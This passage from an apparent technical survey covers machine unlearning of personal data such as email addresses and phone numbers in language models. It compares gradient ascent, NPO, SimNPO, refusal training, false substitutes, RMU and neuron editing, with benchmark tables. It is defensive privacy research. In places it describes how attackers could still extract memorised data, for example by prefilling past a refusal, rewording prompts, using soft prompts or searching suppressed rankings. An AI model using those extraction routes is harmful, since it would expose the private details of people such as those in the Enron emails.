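Here N(x) is the model's output for input x, and ∇N(x) is the change in weights that raises this output fastest. The label y is +1 or −1, and λ measures how much the example shaped the weights. An ascent step on one example subtracts a multiple of that example's term. A step of the right size cancels the term and leaves a sum over the remaining examples, which is the form retraining would produce.

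For linear models, the result is provably close to the retrained model. The proof for two-layer networks is weaker because many different sets of weights can have this form. It shows that the treated network nearly meets a condition that any fully retrained network would meet, but it does not show that the two networks match.

A language model violates almost every assumption of the proof. The inputs must be nearly orthogonal, with so little in common that cancelling one term barely affects the others, but emails share greetings, headers and signatures. The main theorem also covers removing only one example with one of two possible labels, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and may have been trained on the same signature hundreds of times. The right step size depends on λ, which a developer would have to estimate for each email. The theory fits the observation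 that gradient ascent first brings a model closer to the retrained one and then overshoots, but it gives no usable rule for when to stop.

### A retain-set loss and a KL penalty

The two usual repairs add a second term to the loss, computed on the retain set, with a weight λ (unrelated to the λ above) that the developer chooses:

L = L_ascent(forget set) + λ · L_keep(retain set)

In gradient difference, L_keep is the ordinary training loss, so the model keeps practising on text it should still handle. The alternative is a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model. At each position in the retained text, it sums over every token v in the vocabulary:

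KL = Σᵥ π_ref(v) · log(π_ref(v) / π_θ(v))

where π_ref is the original model's probability and π_θ the current one. The penalty is zero when the two models agree exactly. For personal data it has one advantage over gradient difference. If the retain set contains other people's emails, ordinary training on them may strengthen the model's memory of their details, whereas the KL penalty only holds its predictions where they were.

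Neither repair changes the ascent term, which still has no lower limit and can eventually outweigh the other term. In a small synthetic experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained with gradient ascent and a retain-set loss still drifted steadily away from the retrained model on the retained data.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues replaced the ascent loss with one derived from preference training, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful. In preference training, people compare two answers to a prompt x and choose the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer y_w and lowers that of the rejected answer y_l, both relative to a frozen copy of the original model called the reference model:

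L_DPO = −(1/β) · E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

E is an average over the data, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is a positive constant. A forget set consists only of rejected answers, so the team dropped the term for y_w and doubled what was left. Because σ(−β log r) = 1/(1 + r^β), this gives negative preference optimization (NPO):

L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β)]

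Differentiating shows how it relates to gradient ascent:

∇L_NPO = E[w · ∇log π_θ], with w = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

The factor ∇log π_θ is the ascent gradient, so NPO is gradient ascent with a weight w on each example. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so w is 1. As the private text becomes less likely, w shrinks towards zero.

With β = 0.1, a common setting, w falls to 0.48 when a sequence is 10⁻⁵ times as likely as before. At 10⁻¹⁰, w is 2 × 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18, and at 10⁻²⁰ it is 0.02. The loss starts at 13.9, drops to 1.9 when the ratio reaches 10⁻¹⁰, and can never fall below zero. If β is close to zero, w stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

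The team also proved that NPO slows the drift in logistic regression, a basic two-class model. The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 makes the distance about a hundred times larger under gradient ascent and about twice as large under NPO. This proof also assumes nearly orthogonal data, and the weights continue to drift under NPO, though more and more slowly.

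On TOFU, the team tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model forget 10% of the authors. NPO with a retain-set loss was the only method that kept most of the model's utility while reaching a forget quality above 0.05, the p-value above which the team considered forgetting meaningful. Giving the retain-set loss more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. The team suggests that this loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model writes fluent but wrong answers, as a retrained model would.

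### SimNPO and the length of a phone number

NPO measures progress against the reference model, and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that this is the wrong baseline. Suppose the original model gave one phone number a probability of 0.9 and another a probability of 10⁻⁸. NPO pushes both down by the same factor, although the second was already safe. In the team's tests, NPO's forget quality was close to zero on answers that the model had memorised strongly. This is a serious weakness for privacy, because strongly memorised strings are the ones that leak. The weight w is also close to 1 for every example early in training, so the first updates are nearly as destructive as gradient ascent.

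Their method, SimNPO, drops the reference model and divides by length. With |y| for the number of tokens in the text to be forgotten, and an optional margin set to zero, its loss is

L_SimNPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + π_θ^(β/|y|))]

and the weight on the ascent gradient becomes

w′ = (1/|y|) · 2π_θ^(β/|y|) / (1 + π_θ^(β/|y|))

The quantity π_θ^(1/|y|) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. SimNPO therefore makes weaker updates when the current model gives the tokens low probability, whatever the original model predicted.

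The gradient of a sequence's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so without the factor 1/|y|, longer sequences can dominate the update. For example, NPO initially gives a ten-token phone number and a hundred-token email signature the same weight of 1, so the signature contributes ten times as many terms. Dividing by length turns each sum into an average, which gives the two strings a similar influence.

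Fan and colleagues tested this on TOFU by splitting the answers to be forgotten by length. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. This difference is weak evidence because both scores are p-values far above 0.05, so the unlearned model is not detectably different from the retrained model on either half. Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on artificial sequences of 5 or 20 symbols and then unlearned some of each. To forget the short sequences as thoroughly as a retrained model, NPO had to lose more performance on the retained data than SimNPO did.

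A developer gets this benefit only by marking just the phone number as the text to forget and treating the words before it as the prompt. If the target is a whole 200-token email, a ten-token phone number makes up only a twentieth of the average, and dividing by length doesn't help.

### Forgetting and utility in recent tests

In their own TOFU tests, with 5% of the authors to forget, Fan and colleagues measured a forget quality of 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO. Utility fell from 0.62 before unlearning to 0.58 with SimNPO and 0.57 with NPO. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both had forget quality near zero.

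Two teams repeated the comparison with 10% of the authors to be forgotten. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, used Llama 2 7B, and Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, used Llama 3.2 1B. The table gives the utility score and the average probability of the true answers about forgotten authors, which should fall to the retrained model's level.

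| Method | Llama 2 7B: answer probability | Llama 2 7B: utility | Llama 3.2 1B: answer probability | Llama 3.2 1B: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

SimNPO kept the most utility in both studies mainly because it forgot the least. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran it on the smaller model with the OpenUnlearning suite's default settings, and it barely forgot anything. Its near-perfect score in the original paper evidently depended on careful tuning. A developer with a real forget set could not tune it this way, because measuring forget quality requires a retrained model for comparison.

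Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also used the privacy part of KnowUndo, a benchmark in which the tester fine-tunes a model on the target information and then tries to remove that information. They scored answers by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct wording a model reproduces in the right order. They also used a second language model to rate how much target information each answer revealed, from 0 (none) to 2 (all of it).

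| Llama 2 7B chat model | Overlap on forget set | Overlap on retain set | Judged leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.665 | 0.698 | 1.82 |
| Retrained model | 0.378 | 0.570 | 0.95 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.039 | 0.406 | 0.04 |
| NPO | 0.322 | 0.426 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.302 | 0.557 | 0.58 |

SimNPO forgets slightly more than retraining and retains almost as much. The judge still found considerable leakage, and even more in the retrained model, whose training data excluded the forget set, so some of the answers must be guessable from the rest of the data. Gradient difference removes nearly all the leakage, including guessable answers, but damages the retained knowledge. SimNPO is the better choice for someone who wants equivalence to retraining, while someone who only wants the model to stop giving out an address might accept the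 damage from gradient difference.

Unlearning seems to work better in larger models. Di Gennaro and colleagues unlearned TOFU authors from Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. The larger models had memorised more beforehand, but similar amounts of memorisation remained at all sizes, and utility was higher in the larger models. Jang and colleagues had earlier found similar results in GPT-Neo.

### Is ascent needed?

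Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, train the model in the ordinary direction, so that it memorises the forget set even better, while a KL penalty holds its predictions on the retain set in place. They then move the original weights the opposite way:

θ_forget = θ_original + α · (θ_original − θ_memorised)

The constant α sets how far the reversal goes. If memorisation takes a single small step, reversing it is exactly gradient ascent, because the KL penalty has no effect on the first step. Over many steps, the two methods differ because memorisation slows down as it succeeds. This limits the distance to be reversed, so the model does not collapse.

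On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, the best version kept utility at 0.65, slightly above the original 0.63. Its forget quality was 0.068, just over the 0.05 threshold and far below the 1.0 of a retrained model. The same study measured a forget quality of 0.007 for NPO and 0.017 for SimNPO. Both differ greatly from the figures of Fan and colleagues, which again shows how much the results depend on the set-up.

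BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, makes the model uncertain about each token of the private text and stops at a fixed level. If H is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and V is the size of the vocabulary, the loss for one token is

max(0, 0.7 · log V − H)

With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BLADE's loss on a token reaches zero when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 1,400 equally likely tokens, and that token then causes no further change. Between forgetting steps, BLADE repairs damage on the retain set. In the KnowUndo privacy test, it cut the overlap on the forget set by 81% and kept 87% of the overlap on the retain set. In a test on the Harry Potter books, using the ascent loss in the same procedure reduced the score for retained knowledge from 0.66 to 0.06, which suggests that the limit on the loss is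 essential.

BLADE has two drawbacks for open-weight models. A model trained with it sometimes answers questions about forgotten people with meaningless strings, which reveals that the developer removed something. BLADE also leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, so that the developer can undo the unlearning by switching them off, but users could do the same. To prevent this, the developer would have to merge the added weights into the original ones before publication and release only the merged model.

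Di Gennaro and colleagues point out a more basic gap in gradient ascent and NPO, which specify what should become less likely but not what the model should produce instead. Their method, MASC, compares each private token with the model's few most likely alternatives and lowers its probability only while it still dominates them. Training stops when few enough private tokens still dominate their alternatives. If each of at least m tokens in a string has a probability of at most ρ among the candidates (the token and its alternatives), the model reproduces the whole string from its original context with probability at most ρᵐ. For a ten-token phone number with ρ = 0.1 and m = 8, this limit is one in a hundred million.

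The guarantee covers only that exact prompt, and the stopping rule again uses an average, here over 8 to 16 monitored examples, so a particular phone number may miss the target. On TOFU, MASC reduced the answer probability to 0.33 with a utility of 0.67, and took 88 seconds compared with 542 for SimNPO. It did worse on news articles, where it kept less than half of the original score for retained knowledge. MASC also doesn't control what the model generates instead. After "you can reach Maria on", the most likely alternatives to her digits are other digits, and the number they form may belong to someone else.

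## Unlearning by training in a substitute answer or disturbing internal signals

Instead of only making private text less likely, a developer can train the model to produce a refusal, a generic or false answer, or a meaningless internal signal in its place. Ren and colleagues class all of these methods as suppression. They have one clear advantage over gradient ascent, because the model can reach the target and training slows down as it gets there.

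To compare these methods, suppose a training email contains the line "send the draft to Maria Keller at mkeller74@example.com" and the model completes it from memory.

### Refusals

To train a refusal, the developer pairs a question x about Maria with a refusal r and uses the ordinary training loss:

L_refuse = −log P(r | x)

Suppose a model had a 0.60 probability of beginning its answer with "m", the first token of a person's address, and training raises the probability of a refusal's first token from almost zero to 0.99. The other tokens now share the remaining 0.01. If they keep their proportions, "m" falls to 0.006 but remains the most likely of them, and the loss does not require that order to change. Users of an open-weight model can block the tokens that open a refusal, or write the first words of the answer themselves, and may then get the address.

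In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can be trained to refuse questions about particular real people. They collected 20 questions on each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages, picked the 466 about whom Llama 3 8B answered most accurately, and tried to make the model withhold answers about a tenth of them. In one method, they trained it to say "I don't know". In another, they trained it to give refusals that contain the person's name, and added training examples by swapping names between questions. In the table, the forget score is the percentage drop in accuracy on new questions about the people to be forgotten. The retain score is the percentage of the original accuracy that remains for everyone else.

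| Method | Forget score, retain-set loss | Retain score, retain-set loss | Forget score, KL penalty | Retain score, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 33.3 | 80.8 | 30.3 | 87.6 |
| "I don't know" | 89.7 | 60.6 | 96.2 | 52.0 |
| Refusal with name | 81.1 | 76.3 | 93.7 | 67.8 |

Refusals hid far more information than NPO did, but they spread to people the model should still discuss. Including the person's name in the refusal reduced this spread, probably because the model could tie the refusal to that name. Without a retain-set loss or a KL penalty, the named refusals reached a forget score of 100 and a retain score of 0.06, so the model answered almost nothing correctly about anyone.

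Small forget sets were also a problem. When Liu and colleagues marked only 1% of the people for forgetting (about five), the retain score for named refusals fell to 28.5, even with the KL penalty. They attribute the drop to their sampling rule, which limited the retained examples in each pass to the number of examples to forget. A developer with five erasure requests would need many more retained examples per pass.

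Unlearning some records can also help protect others. *PrivUn* (2026) describes tests on Enron data in which methods unlearned only 5% of the records marked for removal, and one type of attack then recovered less than 1% of the other marked records as well. This protection did not follow social ties between the people in the data, so a developer could not easily predict whom it would cover. It was also much weaker against a harder attack.

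The choice of training prompts also matters. A model that refuses the question "What is Maria Keller's email address?" may still complete "send the draft to Maria Keller at" with her address, which is closer to how addresses leak. *RULE* (2025) therefore trains the model to refuse both fill-in-the-blank prompts and questions, and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to extend the refusals to other wordings.

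### Generic answers and false facts

A substitute can also imitate what the model would have written if it had never seen the text. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried this with Llama 2 7B and the Harry Potter books. They considered gradient ascent unsuitable because lowering the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would just make "Hermione" more likely. Instead, they estimated a plausible alternative for every token in the books in two ways.

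They first trained a second copy of the model further on the books. Tokens whose scores rose in this "reinforced" copy were likely to be specific to Harry Potter, so the team lowered their scores:

v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_original)

Here v is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and α was 5. The team also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The original model then predicted the next tokens of the text with these terms replaced. The team combined the two estimates into training targets and trained the model to produce them after the *original* text. For Maria, the developer would have the model continue "send the draft to Anna Weber at" and train it to give the same continuation after Maria's name.

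The final training took about one hour on a single graphics processor. The model's score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 on a set of 300 prompts. After the training, it wrote that Harry's two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". Its accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 points.

Facts about the books remained in the model after the treatment, and *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily brought them back. The treatment also produced falsehoods about a real person. According to *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the published model's answers denied that J.K. Rowling had written the series and credited one of the books to somebody else.

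A later version of the method targets real people. A model writes passages about unrelated people, and the developer replaces their names with the target's and trains the treated model on the result. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with ten people from Wikipedia. The treated model then gave New York City as the birthplace of Benedetto Varchi, a Renaissance historian from Florence. It also generated claims that Wilhelm Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century scholar born in the German village of Rantzau, was born in New York State and had been Chancellor of Germany. Similar false claims about a living person could do more harm than the original leak.

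Sun and colleagues argue that false facts only add wrong answers beside the right one, so a question that rules out the wrong answers may still bring out the truth. Their alternative, DF-MCQ, uses multiple-choice questions about the person and trains the model to find every option equally likely:

L = Σ KL(P(option | question) ‖ equal probabilities)

A second term keeps the model's choices on questions about other people unchanged. The developer needs 300 to 400 questions per person but not the correct answers, which helps when those answers are private. Afterwards, the model declined 92.7% of open questions about the targets, typically by replying that it had no information on them, which sounds more like ignorance than a refusal to answer. But the team adjusted the learning rate until such replies appeared, so the refusal rate is weak evidence that the model lost the facts. The questions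 also concerned biographies, and a model that cannot choose between four addresses might still complete Maria's address in its original context.

### Proactive Privacy Amnesia

*Proactive Privacy Amnesia for Large Language Models* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PPA, a method designed for identifiers such as phone numbers and postal addresses. PPA combines gradient ascent on very few tokens with training in a false substitute. It handles one person at a time, in three steps.

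**Sensitivity analysis** looks for the token that unlocks the rest of the identifier. If Hₖ is the model's loss on token k, given the person's name and the tokens before it, the memorisation factor is

Dₖ = (Hₖ − Hₖ₊₁) / Hₖ

The factor is large when a hard-to-predict token comes just before an easy one. Suppose the losses on "m", "keller", "7", "4" and "@" in Maria's address are 1.2, 0.9, 2.0, 0.1 and 0.05. The factors for the first four tokens are 0.25, −1.22, 0.95 and 0.50, so "7" is the key token, after which the model can easily predict the rest.

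**Selective forgetting** applies gradient ascent to the key token alone, so the model becomes less likely to write "7" after "mkeller".

**Memory implanting** then trains the model in the ordinary way on Maria's name followed by an invented address, such as jtanner52@example.com.

The main experiment used Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Enron emails and covered the phone numbers of 468 people and the postal addresses of 790. The team attacked each model with reworded questions, standard prompts and "soft prompts", which are numerical inputs optimised to draw out personal information. The phone column below gives exact matches, averaged over the three attacks. The address column gives a risk score with partial credit, such as 0.3 for the right street. GPT-4o rated the model's email writing from 1 to 10.

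| Defence | Phone matches | Perplexity | Email writing | Address risk | Perplexity | Email writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 60.8 | 16.2 | 5.0 |
| The word "dummy" as the answer | 53.3 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 59.2 | 16.7 | 5.2 |
| False identifier only | 20.2 | 14.6 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 14.4 | 5.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 | 2.9 | infinite | 1.0 |
| PPA | 0.0 | 16.0 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 19.5 | 3.6 |

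PPA stopped every phone number leak in these tests and left the model about as useful as before. It did the same with Llama 3 8B. In a smaller test with the email addresses of 281 people, the model leaked none after PPA, while training in false addresses alone left an exact-match score of 17.

Postal addresses were harder to protect, perhaps because they are longer and less regular. PPA cut the risk score by 88% compared with no defence, but only by 26% compared with false addresses alone, and the model's email writing got clearly worse. On Llama 3 8B, soft prompts extracted more from the PPA model (risk score 25.8) than from the one with false addresses alone (18.2).

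Implanting the substitute restored most of the model's utility. Without it, ascent on the key token alone raised perplexity to 298 in the phone test. Confining ascent to a single token made little difference in that test, since ascent on the entire number followed by implanting the substitute gave a perplexity of 16.3 and an average risk score of only 0.2. The choice of token did matter, because the average risk score was 26.7 when the team always applied ascent to the first token of the number, 2.3 for the second and 1.1 for the third. For postal addresses, confining ascent to one token did more to protect the model's utility. Perplexity was 33.6 when the team applied ascent to the full address, compared with 19.5 for PPA.

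Making a model forget one token may leave the others memorized. Kuo and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker the start of each phone number, up to and including the key token. The exact-match score for PPA rose from 0 to 9.8, but stayed far below the 69.1 for false numbers alone. In one Houston number, the key token was the first digit after the area code, so an attacker who knows the area code can try all ten digits.

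Every attack also started from the person's name. The original text is usually a stronger prompt, and PPA trains on a short template with the name. These results therefore don't show that Maria's address is safe when the model is prompted with "send the draft to Maria Keller at".

PPA may push a protected number too far down the ranking. Ten protected numbers had an average exposure of 0.05, which places a typical true number in about the last 3% of the ranking. By comparison, ten numbers that had never been at risk averaged 1.57 in the undefended model. Someone who suspects that PPA was applied to Maria's number could search the ranking from the bottom, which would cut the number of candidates by a factor of about thirty.

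### Steering hidden vectors towards noise

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) gives the model no new answer to learn. It changes the hidden vectors that the private text produces partway through the network, so that later layers have nothing useful to work with. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the method for removing whole areas of knowledge. Let h(x) be the hidden vector for text x at a chosen layer, h₀(x) the same vector in the original model, and u a random direction of length 1, which the developer draws once and then keeps fixed. The loss is

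L = E_forget ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

The first term moves the vectors for private text towards the point c·u, where the constant c sets the point's distance from the origin. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the vectors for retained text where they were. The loss depends only on the chosen layer, so training can stop the computation there. Training also updates only that layer and the two before it, which together with the early stop saves a lot of memory.

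A fixed target moves the hidden vectors for every private passage toward the same point, and a random target has no particular meaning in the later layers. An early version instead used the difference between the hidden vectors for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a topic. This contrast makes sense for a field of knowledge but has no obvious equivalent for an email address.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain why the output becomes nonsense. If steering succeeds, every token in a private passage has the hidden vector c·u + ε, where ε is a small error. With g for the calculation in the later layers and W for the unembedding matrix, the token scores are approximately

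W · (g(c·u) + ∇g · ε)

The first part is the same for all private passages, so it contains nothing about Maria. The second part depends on the error, which the team models as random noise. The model therefore has little information for choosing one token over another. After "send the draft to Maria Keller at", it might produce unrelated fragments.

RMU needs careful tuning. Dang and colleagues found that the first loss term fails to converge when the original vectors are longer than c, which happens in the middle and later layers. Their adaptive version replaces c with a multiple of each vector's original length. A value of c that works on one model is also a poor guide to the value another model needs. When Ashuach and colleagues adapted RMU to single sensitive tokens, they used c = 1,000 on Llama 3 8B and c = 0.16 on GPT-J for email addresses.

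*Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) shows that a single forget-set token in an unrelated question can also disrupt the answer, much like a backdoor trigger. Names are especially problematic, because a request for a birthday card for a different Maria shares a token with the private email. The study proposes adding random noise during training as a remedy. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tries to limit the damage by moving only the vector components that matter most for the forget set.

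For an open-weight model, the bigger weakness is that RMU leaves all weights after the chosen layer unchanged. Any neurons in those layers that make the digits of Maria's address more likely remain intact and lack only the signal that used to activate them. *The WMDP Benchmark* also excludes later fine-tuning from its threat model, on the grounds that a company hosting a model can apply unlearning just before serving it, but a developer who publishes the weights cannot do this.

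### What users can see

The three kinds of replacement look different to someone who asks about Maria and then about Petra Nowak, an invented person who does not appear in the training data. The replies below are illustrative.

| Prompt | After refusal training | After a false substitute | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller's email address? | "I can't help with inquiries about Maria Keller." | "jtanner52@example.com" | "of 4 -- und the the" |
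| Petra Nowak's email address? | "I don't know" or a guess | "I don't know" or a guess | "I don't know" or a guess |
| Write Maria Keller a birthday card | A card or a refusal | A card | A card or nonsense |

The refusal identifies Maria as someone whose data the developer tried to remove, and attackers can search for such replies. A nonsense reply also identifies her, and is less useful to honest users. Some newer variants of RMU avoid nonsense by steering the model's internal signals towards a meaningful target. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes one that steers them towards a region associated with unanswerable questions, and another, ReVa, that uses a refusal vector. These variants produce more readable answers, but refusals given only for people whose data was treated still identify those people.

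A plausible false address is the least conspicuous substitute and the closest to what a retrained model might produce, since that model could also guess an address for Maria. But the invented address or phone number may belong to a real person, who would then receive Maria's messages. A developer can prevent this by using addresses and numbers reserved for examples and fiction, but anyone who recognises a reserved number will know that the developer put it there.

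## Finding privacy neurons and switching them off

Neuron editing acts directly on the neurons that make the model more likely to output Maria's address. RMU leaves those neurons intact. In the simplest version, a developer scores each neuron by how much it contributes to a private string, then sets the activations of the highest scorers to zero. This takes far less computation than retraining, and in several experiments it made memorised strings much harder to extract. But when researchers also compared the edited model with one that had never been trained on the strings, they found that much of the memorisation remained.

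### How DEPN scores a neuron

*DEPN* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach as a privacy defence. It built on work that interpreted feed-forward blocks as key-value memories, and on later work that traced individual facts to "knowledge neurons".

To score a neuron for Maria's phone number, DEPN gives the model the text around the number and raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value, β. Along the way, it measures the gradient, which is how fast the log-probability of the number changes with the activation. With X for the surrounding text, Y for the number and a for the activation, the score is

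score = ∫₀^β [∂ log P(Y | X, a) / ∂a] da

Researchers call this an integrated gradient. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so the score equals

log P(Y | X, β) − log P(Y | X, 0)

This is the amount by which the log-probability would fall if the developer switched off this neuron and no other. A score of 2.3 corresponds to a tenfold drop in probability. DEPN approximates the integral with 20 equal steps:

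score ≈ (β/20) · Σₛ ∂ log P(Y | X, sβ/20) / ∂a, for s = 1 to 20

The probability of the full number is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms and every digit counts towards the score. The earlier knowledge-neuron method could handle only one token at a time.

An invented example shows why the gradient at the normal activation isn't enough. Suppose the probability of a digit is σ(4a − 2), an S-shaped curve, where a is the neuron's activation and is normally 2. The probability is then 0.9975 with the neuron on and 0.1192 with it off, so the exact score is 2.12. At the normal activation, the model is almost certain of the digit, and a small change in activation barely affects the probability. Multiplying the gradient there by the activation therefore gives only 0.02, while the 20-step sum gives 1.95.

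The score can miss redundant neurons. If two neurons both make the model more likely to output the number and either is sufficient, switching off one changes little, so both get low scores.

Different sentences produce different rankings, so DEPN counts how many sentences give each neuron a high score and selects the neurons with the highest counts. It then sets their activations to zero. Since a feed-forward block's output is the sum a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ + …, this has the same effect as setting each selected neuron's column nⱼ to zero. A developer can therefore build the edit into the weights before publishing them, and users cannot simply leave it out as they could a filter.

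### What DEPN removed from BERT

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, an early language model that fills in missing words, on the Enron emails. They tried to remove 20 phone numbers that the model had memorised by switching off 200 of its 36,864 feed-forward neurons. They also tried to remove 100 randomly chosen private texts, using the model's perplexity on those texts to measure protection (higher is better).

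| Model | Exposure of phone numbers | Perplexity on private texts | Perplexity on other Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the emails | 1.58 | 10.05 | 25.23 |
| Fine-tuned on the emails | 15.74 | 2.30 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned, then DEPN | 9.78 | 3.67 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned with differential privacy | 3.12 | 8.82 | 5.43 |

DEPN hardly affected the model's performance on other emails, and running it on the phone numbers took 2.4% as long as the fine-tuning. Differentially private training protected the phone numbers far better, but took about 75 times as long as DEPN and produced a worse model. The team also tested 20 names, but the printed mean reciprocal ranks before and after DEPN (1.21 and 1.15) are hard to interpret because they exceed the metric's maximum of 1.

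The removal was far from complete, because an attacker would still need almost 300 times fewer guesses than with the model that never saw the emails. The numbers that occurred most often were the most exposed after editing. Those that occurred at least ten times fell from an exposure of 23.15, at or near the top of a list of ten million candidates, to 15.59, a rank of about 200.

Part of the effect also did not depend on finding the right neurons. When Wu and colleagues switched off the same number of neurons at random, exposure fell from 15.54 to 12.48, slightly over half the drop that DEPN achieved from the same starting point. This is probably because the model must predict every digit correctly to recite a number, and almost any damage to the network can make it get one wrong. Choosing neurons by score instead of at random made the attacker's search six to seven times longer.

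Changing the prompt undid most of the protection. The team used other wordings to try to extract phone numbers that had followed "Contact me at" in the training emails.

| Prompt | Exposure before | Exposure after | Guesses needed, as a multiple of the number before |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Contact me at" | 12.52 | 9.77 | 6.73 |
| "Contact me:" | 12.50 | 9.68 | 7.06 |
| "Call me at" | 12.31 | 11.82 | 1.40 |
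| "My phone number is" | 13.41 | 12.96 | 1.37 |
| "You can call me at" | 13.04 | 12.84 | 1.15 |

Wu and colleagues regard this as evidence of robustness because exposure fell for every prompt. But a drop of 0.2, as in the last row, makes the attacker's search only 15% longer. The edit seems to have weakened the connection between one phrase and the number but left the number accessible through others. An attacker can try as many wordings as they like, so the least protected one matters most.

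DEPN also lost its effect as the number of items grew.

| Phone numbers to remove | Neurons switched off | Exposure before | Exposure after | Perplexity on other emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 15.74 | 9.78 | 3.11 |
| 100 | 500 | 12.46 | 10.47 | 3.33 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 8.32 | 8.03 | 3.81 |

For 1,000 numbers, the attacker's search became about a fifth longer, while perplexity on other emails rose by a quarter. The larger sets include numbers the model had memorised less strongly, which leaves less to remove, but 8.03 is still far above the untrained model's 1.58. One possible reason is that different numbers depend on different neurons, so few neurons get votes from many sentences. DEPN is therefore better suited to a handful of known leaks than to cleaning a whole training set, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

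### Training a switch for every neuron

DEPN scores neurons individually and can miss neurons that matter only as a group. In *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) search for the whole set at once. They freeze the model's weights, attach a switch to every neuron and train only the switches. The neurons they search include units in both the attention and feed-forward blocks.

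The switch, or mask, mᵢ multiplies neuron i by 1 to leave it on or by 0 to turn it off. A switch with only two positions has no useful gradient, so ordinary training cannot adjust it. Chen and colleagues therefore give each neuron a trainable number αᵢ and draw its mask at random during training:

sᵢ = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + log αᵢ) / 0.025)

mᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2sᵢ − 0.1))

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. Dividing by 0.025 pushes sᵢ close to 0 or 1 in most draws. The second formula then stretches the range slightly and cuts off the ends, so most masks are exactly 0 or 1. A larger αᵢ makes "on" more likely, and because sᵢ changes smoothly with αᵢ, training can adjust αᵢ. After training, the team drops the random part and computes each mask from σ(log αᵢ) alone.

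Training alternates between two opposed losses, the gradient ascent loss on the private tokens and the ordinary training loss on the whole passage. The ascent loss still has no lower limit, but each switch can at most turn a neuron off, so training cannot keep pushing the weights further from their original values.

Both losses include a size penalty equal to −η times the expected share of neurons left on, with η = 5. Keeping more neurons on lowers this penalty, so a neuron should stay off only if that hides enough private text to outweigh the increase in the penalty.

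The team tested the method on GPT-Neo models, whose pre-training data included the Enron emails, and on the same models fine-tuned on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The table reports extraction likelihood and memorisation accuracy, both defined earlier, as percentages.

| Data and model | Treatment | Extraction likelihood, private | Memorisation accuracy, private | Memorisation accuracy, other text |
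|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 125 million | None | 12.1 | 45.8 | 55.6 |
| | Gradient ascent | 2.8 | 19.2 | 51.8 |
| | Learned masks | 0.9 | 5.6 | 52.4 |
| Enron, 1.3 billion | None | 10.7 | 52.2 | 67.1 |
| | Learned masks | 1.3 | 17.7 | 63.2 |
| Court, 1.3 billion | None | 2.5 | 63.3 | 80.0 |
| | Learned masks | 0.6 | 20.0 | 74.7 |

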